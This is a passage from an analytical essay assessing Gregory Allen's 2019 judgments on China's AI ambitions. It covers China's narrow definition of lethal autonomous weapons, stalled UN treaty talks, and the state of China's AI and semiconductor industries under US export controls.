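China's diplomats listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. The Blowfish A2 clearly has only one of them:

| Characteristic | What China means by it | Does the Blowfish A2 have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough to kill | Yes, once armed |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Unclear from Ziyan's advertising |
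| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Almost certainly not, since a customer would want to be able to call it back |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims regardless of conditions or targets | Not as advertised; Ziyan offers "targeted precision strikes" |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No sign of this |

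China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) made explicit that its proposed ban would cover only systems with "all of the five characteristics". China considered autonomous weapons "acceptable" if humans could suspend them at any time and they complied with the law of war, and it would leave each country to regulate its own. China did not change the criteria in its contributions through 2025, according to Gerald Mako's analysis for the Lieber Institute, *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026).

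Even a simple land mine would fall outside the ban because it doesn't learn, although it is lethal, works without human control, can't be called off and kills whoever steps on it. It is hard to imagine an army wanting a weapon that met all five criteria, because it would be nearly as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. The law of war also already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The PLA's own dictionary defines AI weapons much more broadly. Kania quotes its 2011 entry, which covers any weapon that uses AI to automatically "pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets".

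China argued in the 2022 paper that a general prohibition could undermine countries' legitimate defence and their peaceful use of the same technology. Russia (2018) also protected its own programmes, arguing in the same talks that existing military systems with a high degree of autonomy should not count as lethal autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has been less critical of China than Allen was. In *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*, the ICRC welcomed China's initiatives and saw parallels with its own approach of prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. But the ICRC's proposed prohibitions would rule out far more than China's five criteria do, because they cover every autonomous weapon that targets people, as well as unpredictable ones such as those controlled by machine learning.

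The position paper is good evidence that China's support for a ban was hollow. It is weaker evidence that Fu Ying and the officials who spoke to Allen were insincere, because they worried mainly about escalation and about wars becoming easier to start. A person can sincerely fear that AI will cause an accidental war and still oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, as many American officials did.

### Deliberate ambiguity

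Kania thought China was being vague on purpose so that it could keep its options open, please the campaigners and put pressure on the United States and other democracies, where public opinion has more influence on military policy. She connected this with the PLA's idea of "legal warfare", which treats international law as a tool to use against an opponent. China's air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day that Chinese delegates called for a ban in Geneva.

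Kania did not think the PLA would rush to use such weapons, however. Its commanders value centralised control and hesitate to give even human subordinates much freedom. The Communist Party also has reasons to fear machines that behave unpredictably. Kania mentions a Chinese chatbot that went offline after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Party. Chinese leaders may therefore have been sincere when they warned about AI and said they wanted to keep it under control, even though they were developing AI weapons and did not want foreigners to limit what they could build.

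Other critics thought "arms race" was the wrong description. Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Beyond the AI Arms Race* (2018) that AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly civilian uses, and that American and Chinese researchers depend on each other's work, so one country can gain without the other losing. Scharre argued more narrowly in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that spending on military AI was too small to qualify as an arms race, in which rivals increase their military spending unusually fast in response to each other. He was more worried that each side would deploy unsafe systems early for fear that the other would deploy first.

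If Scharre is right, a government could show it was serious without signing a treaty, by testing its weapons thoroughly before using them. But outsiders can see very little of this testing. Mako writes that China, like other major powers, reveals little about how it reviews the legality of new weapons.

### What China did next

The PLA was much less willing to talk than the diplomats. In a May 2022 article for CSIS, Allen, who had just left the Pentagon, wrote that China's military had refused to discuss the risks of military AI with its American counterpart. This refusal suggests that the people who shared their fears with Allen in 2018 had little influence over the people who ran the weapons programmes. It doesn't prove the PLA was indifferent to the risks, because the PLA has often cut off contact with the Pentagon over unrelated disputes such as Taiwan.

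Political leaders made more progress. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was the first of its kind between the two countries, but it required little of either, because neither was known to want a machine to make that decision and neither agreed to any inspection. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue* (2026). After Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks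 contained that agreement.

At the UN, China has supported negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but only "when the conditions are mature", as it said in a 2025 statement. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution urging progress towards such an agreement. China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

A CCW conference in Geneva tried to start treaty negotiations in November 2026. China, Iran and many European states said they supported a new protocol or would accept one, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. But all 128 parties have to agree, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The parties settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus,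 an instrument" that may not be binding. They will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, 2026). China's position was more helpful than Russia's or America's, but it carried little risk, because China could expect Russia to block a treaty anyway.

Zeng's deadline of 2025 has also passed. He seems to have been right that autonomous weapons would spread, but too early in predicting when they would be commonplace. Brazil's delegate told the Geneva conference that they were "already in use", but the Straits Times, in *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), still wrote that weapons with minimal human oversight "may become common". In Ukraine, human pilots still choose the targets for most drones. Under the definition the Chinese government uses at the UN, there may be no lethal autonomous weapons at all.

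## How did Allen judge China's AI and chip industries, and was he right?

Twelve of the 16 judgments that CNAS published in 2019 are about economic and technological competition. In the first two, Allen wrote that China's leaders considered AI critical to future military and economic power, and that they wanted to lead the world in it while depending less on imports. These are among his safest claims, because Xi Jinping had made both points. At a Politburo study session in October 2018, Xi said that core AI technologies should be "firmly grasped in our own hands".

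In judgments 7 to 16, Allen assessed how close China was to these goals. He thought it was already among the leaders in AI research and products, and that it was behind in chips but had good prospects. He was right that chips would become the centre of the competition, but he underestimated how thoroughly the United States could cut China off from foreign chip factories and equipment.

### A race of two giants

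In July 2018 Xue Lan of Tsinghua University told the World Peace Forum that China was "in a race of 'two giants' with the U.S." Tsinghua's survey ranked China first for AI papers, highly cited papers, patents and venture capital, and second for the number of AI companies and the size of its AI workforce. Allen agreed, with caveats, that China had joined the top group two years before the AIDP's deadline.

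His main examples were SenseTime, which claimed its revenue had grown 400 percent a year for three years, and DJI, which had 74 percent of the world market for consumer drones. Both also showed how much China gained from open borders. DJI's American office wrote all of its flight software, and American parts, mostly chips, made up nearly 35 percent of its materials cost. More than half of China's AI papers had foreign co-authors.

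DJI still dominates its market, but SenseTime has done less well. The United States put SenseTime on a trade blacklist in October 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, and newer companies have since overtaken it, including DeepSeek, which started in 2023.

Ding rated China lower. His index put China at about half the American level, leading in data but not in hardware, research or commercial activity. Allen's claim about the top group could still be true, since a country can be a clear second and far behind the first. But Ding's index contradicts the belief, which Allen attributed to China's government and industry, that they had "largely closed the gap". ChatGPT's release in November 2022 supported Ding, because no Chinese company had anything comparable.

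The gap is now much smaller. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, and they trail the leading American systems by some months. It is less clear how much of this progress is China's own work. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A US official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

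Allen was also right to worry about a financial bubble. In 2017, Chinese startups received 48 percent of the world's equity investment in AI startups, compared with 38 percent for American ones, but most of the money went to a few companies with very high valuations. In 2024, private investors put about $109 billion into American AI and about $9 billion into Chinese AI, according to Stanford's AI Index.

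### Four weaknesses

The four weaknesses Allen discussed were top talent, technical standards, software frameworks and semiconductors.

Tsinghua counted 28,536 AI specialists in the United States and ranked 5,518 of them (19.3 percent) as top talent, compared with 977 of 18,232 (5.4 percent) in China. The investor Kai-Fu Lee thought this gap in top talent hardly mattered, because AI had entered an age of application in which many good engineers were worth more than a few brilliant ones, but many of the people Allen met disagreed.

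China has since closed much of the gap in AI talent. The research group MacroPolo, which used papers at a leading AI conference to identify top researchers, found that the share working in China rose from 11 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2022, while the share working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 percent. In 2025 a Hoover Institution study found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked abroad.

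Standards have mattered less than Allen expected. He was thinking of mobile phones, where Qualcomm owned patents that every maker of CDMA phones had to use. AI has so far had no equivalent, and the protocols that connect models to other software are mostly free to use.

Software frameworks are collections of ready-made code for building AI systems. The most popular ones, such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, were American. PyTorch is still the usual choice, even in Chinese laboratories, but it is open source, so the US government can't easily cut off China's access to it. China's dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, is more serious because code written for CUDA takes work to move to a Chinese chip.

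### ZTE and the push for self-reliance

In April 2018, China's leaders saw how dangerous the fourth weakness was. The US Commerce Department banned American companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, because ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE couldn't build its products without American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks. The Trump administration lifted the ban in July after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine. Tan Tieniu told China's legislators that the country needed its own core technologies to avoid "repeating this disaster".

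Allen concluded that China wanted to keep buying foreign technology in the short term while it built replacements. He noted that this plan predated the ZTE ban, which only made it more urgent. The two aims are hard to combine, because a country that announces it will replace its suppliers gives their governments a reason to cut it off before it is ready.

Allen did not expect China to stagnate as the Soviet Union had. Well into the 1980s, the Soviet Union used its smuggled chipmaking equipment mainly for the military, so its factories never reached the scale they needed to compete. China gave foreign technology, including stolen technology, to companies that sold worldwide. One of his examples has not held up. He wrote that a state-owned company had "sought to steal" American memory-chip technology, citing a 2018 criminal charge, but a US judge acquitted the company, Fujian Jinhua, in 2024.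 His general argument has held up well, since China's AI and electronics companies have kept improving despite American restrictions.

Allen had written of "tens of billions of dollars" in state spending, but the amount is disputed. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, estimated for CSET that the Chinese government spent $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion on AI research and development in 2018. They multiplied official research spending totals by the share of AI projects in two large grant programmes, about 1 to 3 percent for basic research and 3 to 10 percent for applied work. Their figure for military spending was mostly guesswork. They had very low confidence in the exact range, but were much surer that the government was not spending tens of billions a year.

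The two estimates measure different things, because Allen gave no time period and counted investment funds as well as research. But his evidence supports a much lower annual figure than readers probably imagined. The Shanghai and Tianjin funds he cited had a combined target of about $29 billion. Acharya and Arnold found that such Chinese funds had together raised no more than a third of their targets, and that most would spend the money over up to ten years. On those assumptions, the two funds would invest about $1 billion a year.

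Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, made a broader criticism, citing Allen's report among analyses that treat China's AI plans as part of a geopolitical contest. In Zeng's account, the national strategy was a loose slogan, and local governments competing for money carried out most of the work. Fourteen provinces had announced 20 AI plans before 2017, and some later relabelled old plans to win support from Beijing. The criticism is a little unfair to Allen, who wrote that regional governments had primary responsibility for carrying out the strategy. But it is a good reason to doubt his assumption that attention and money from the top would produce results. In Wuhan, for example, a chip project with a planned budget of 128 billion yuan collapsed in 2021 without producing a chip.

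### The case for Chinese AI chips

Allen was most original, and most mistaken, about chips. His argument has four steps:

1. Computing power often limits what the most advanced AI can do.
2. Chips designed only for AI can beat GPUs, even if they come from factories with older equipment.
3. Chinese factories could already make chips at the 28 nm process node, which Google had used for its first AI chip.
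4. China could therefore combine its good chip designers with its older factories, and its prospects were better in AI chips than in semiconductors as a whole.

Allen was clearly right about the importance of semiconductors. He predicted that they would probably be the focus of national competition in AI outside military uses, and credited the researcher Tim Hwang with publishing the idea first. In 2019 many commentators still thought that China's main advantage would be its huge supply of data. Allen answered that most data is useful for only one application and that computers can sometimes generate their own.

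The second step depends heavily on Google's chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Allen wrote that it was 15 to 30 times faster than contemporary GPUs "for AI workloads". *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) is the source of this figure. In its tests, the TPU was about 15 times as fast as an Nvidia K80 GPU and 29 times as fast as an Intel Haswell processor.

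This test covered inference (running a finished model), not training. The TPU multiplied 8-bit whole numbers, which are usually precise enough for inference, but almost all training at the time required floating-point arithmetic. Google bought ordinary GPUs for training.

The K80 was a 28 nm chip too, so the comparison also doesn't show that a chip made on an old process node can beat a newer GPU. Nvidia later released the P40, a 16 nm GPU with a peak speed of 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The TPU's peak was 92 trillion, only about twice as high, though it used far less power. Jouppi and colleagues left the P40 out of their tests because it was not available in early 2015, and they didn't know how much of its peak speed it would reach in practice.

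Allen's example therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that China could use old equipment to make good chips for running models. Old equipment is little help in making chips to train the most advanced models. In 2017 Nvidia began adding special circuits for AI to its GPUs, which removed much of the advantage of a custom design, and Google moved its later TPUs to newer nodes. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training, while still trying to use Huawei's for inference. Huawei has trained its own models on its chips, though, so training on them is possible.

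Huawei was also Allen's best evidence for the fourth step. Its Kirin 980 and Apple's chip were the only two 7 nm phone processors in the world. But the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured both, and in 2020 new American rules forced TSMC to stop making chips for Huawei. Huawei's designers were as good as Allen thought, but for years they had no factory that could make their most advanced chips.

### How the forecasts turned out

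Allen reported that SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, hoped to reach 7 nm in the early 2020s, and it did. The analysis firm TechInsights found a 7 nm SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022, and Huawei put one in a phone in 2023. SMIC had been about five years behind its foreign rivals at 14 nm but was three or four years behind TSMC at 7 nm, so Allen was also right that the gap might shrink. The gap grew again at 5 nm, which TSMC began making in 2020. SMIC's nearest equivalent did not appear in a phone until late 2025.

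Allen also cited a forecast from China's semiconductor association that Chinese producers would supply 49 percent of domestic demand by the end of 2019. The market research firm IC Insights later estimated that chips made in China accounted for 15.7 percent of the Chinese market that year, and those made by Chinese-owned companies for only 6.1 percent. Most of the difference probably comes from definitions. The association's industry totals add up the sales of designers, factories and packaging firms, so the same chip can count more than once, while IC Insights counted only finished production. The 49 percent figure was far too high as a measure of what Chinese companies can make themselves, which is what matters in an embargo.

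Allen's most important forecast was that within five years China would secure a lasting advantage in many markets for AI applications and narrow the gap in many kinds of chips. He assumed there would be no Chinese economic crisis and no major change in US policy "to increase competitiveness". The CHIPS Act of August 2022, which provided $52 billion for the American semiconductor industry, fits that description better than the export controls of that October, which were meant to hold China back. But the controls were a much bigger change than Allen had allowed for, which makes his chip forecast hard to judge. Chinese companies gained ground in older kinds of chips, which the controls mostly didn't cover. In AI applications, they were strong in drones and surveillance by early 2024, but American companies led in chatbots.

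### Export controls and the Nvidia dispute

In August 2022 the Commerce Department ordered Nvidia to stop selling its A100, then its most important chip, to Chinese customers. The order put about $400 million of sales at risk, according to The Wire China (2023). On 7 October the department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them to the whole of China. Japan and the Netherlands announced their own equipment controls in March 2023.

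Allen became one of the best-known defenders of this policy. In CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, he wrote that Chinese chip designers had been perhaps only a year behind Nvidia before the controls, which fits his view in 2019. But he put Chinese equipment makers more than 15 years behind and thought that "China could spend a trillion dollars and still fail". He had rated China's prospects in equipment higher in 2019, because European companies had signed deals to supply machines for 7 nm production. The most important was an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on a chip. The Dutch government never allowed its maker, ASML, to deliver it.

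His advice had changed too. He ended the 2019 report by telling American leaders that they had more power over their own country's competitiveness than over China's and should "prioritize accordingly". Later he argued that China had already decided to replace its foreign suppliers, so selling it more chips would not reverse that decision. He did not think the export controls would work forever. He told NPR in 2024 that EUV was "astonishingly hard" but added, "I'm not saying China can never get there." In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had apparently built a prototype EUV machine.

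Critics think the controls have partly backfired. ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank, argued that they had limited success and spurred China to develop its own suppliers. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argued more moderately that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. Allen's account of 2018 weakens ITIF's argument, because China was pursuing self-reliance long before the controls.

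Chinese companies have got around the controls in several ways. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes how ByteDance and Alibaba trained models on American chips in other countries. Huawei used shell companies to order chips from TSMC, and Allen reported in March 2025 that it had obtained more than two million AI chip dies this way. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the A100. If those sales went ahead, China could buy twice as much AI computing power as it could make, according to a report described in Wu and Gorin's *How Buying Nvidia H200 Chips Could Boost China's AI Power*.

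Smuggling became a political scandal in November 2026, when leaks linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Nvidia's board forced him out and reinstated him 11 days later. Huang denied that Nvidia had broken any trade laws. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) put the value of restricted chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimated that China had received more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of them. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, that is roughly a million chips. At $20,000 each, they would cost about $20 billion, about twice the ChinaTechNews figure.

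On 16 November the Commerce Department closed the loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares two paths the United States could now take. The table shows how many times more computing power it estimates the United States would have than Chinese companies could use:

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
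|---|---|---|---|
| Let China rent computing power through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce strict controls and end H200 sales | 12 | 17 | 5 |

These figures are scenarios, but even the lowest would leave China far behind in 2030, eleven years after Allen called its prospects in AI chips strong. According to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, Chinese analysts conceded that tighter controls could limit access to advanced computing but also expected a faster move to domestic chips.

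### Chinese companies and the security services

Finally, Allen argued that commercial success in AI and chips would also strengthen China's military and intelligence agencies. He claimed that essentially all major Chinese technology firms "cooperate extensively" with them and "are legally required to do so". To support the legal claim, he cited Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, which obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work "in accordance with the law".

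Lawyers disagree about how much Article 7 requires. In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that the state could not use the law to make Huawei plant spyware in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that legal limits don't protect a company that the Communist Party wants to pressure. Jeremy Daum of Yale thought that critics had made too much of the law's wording, partly because the authorities could apply pressure without it. Clarke and Daum are probably right that practice matters more than the text, which makes Article 7 weak evidence for Allen's claim. It also concerns intelligence work, not military contracts, and a duty to help when asked doesn't show that every major firm is already helping extensively.

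Procurement records are better evidence, at least for the military. The Wire China found that at least 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations that the US government had blacklisted for military ties, though not every deal included Nvidia products. CSET's earlier study of PLA purchases found no orders for advanced Chinese-designed AI chips, but it could identify only 97 chips in all. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, based on an analysis of thousands of PLA documents, concluded that access to American computing power would help the PLA develop and use military AI.

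Allen made a similar argument in an NPR interview on 2 December 2026, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026). He explained how advanced American chips reaching China could threaten US military superiority. Huang has repeatedly said that the Chinese military doesn't want Nvidia's products. The procurement records contradict this, but they don't show how much the chips have improved any Chinese weapon.
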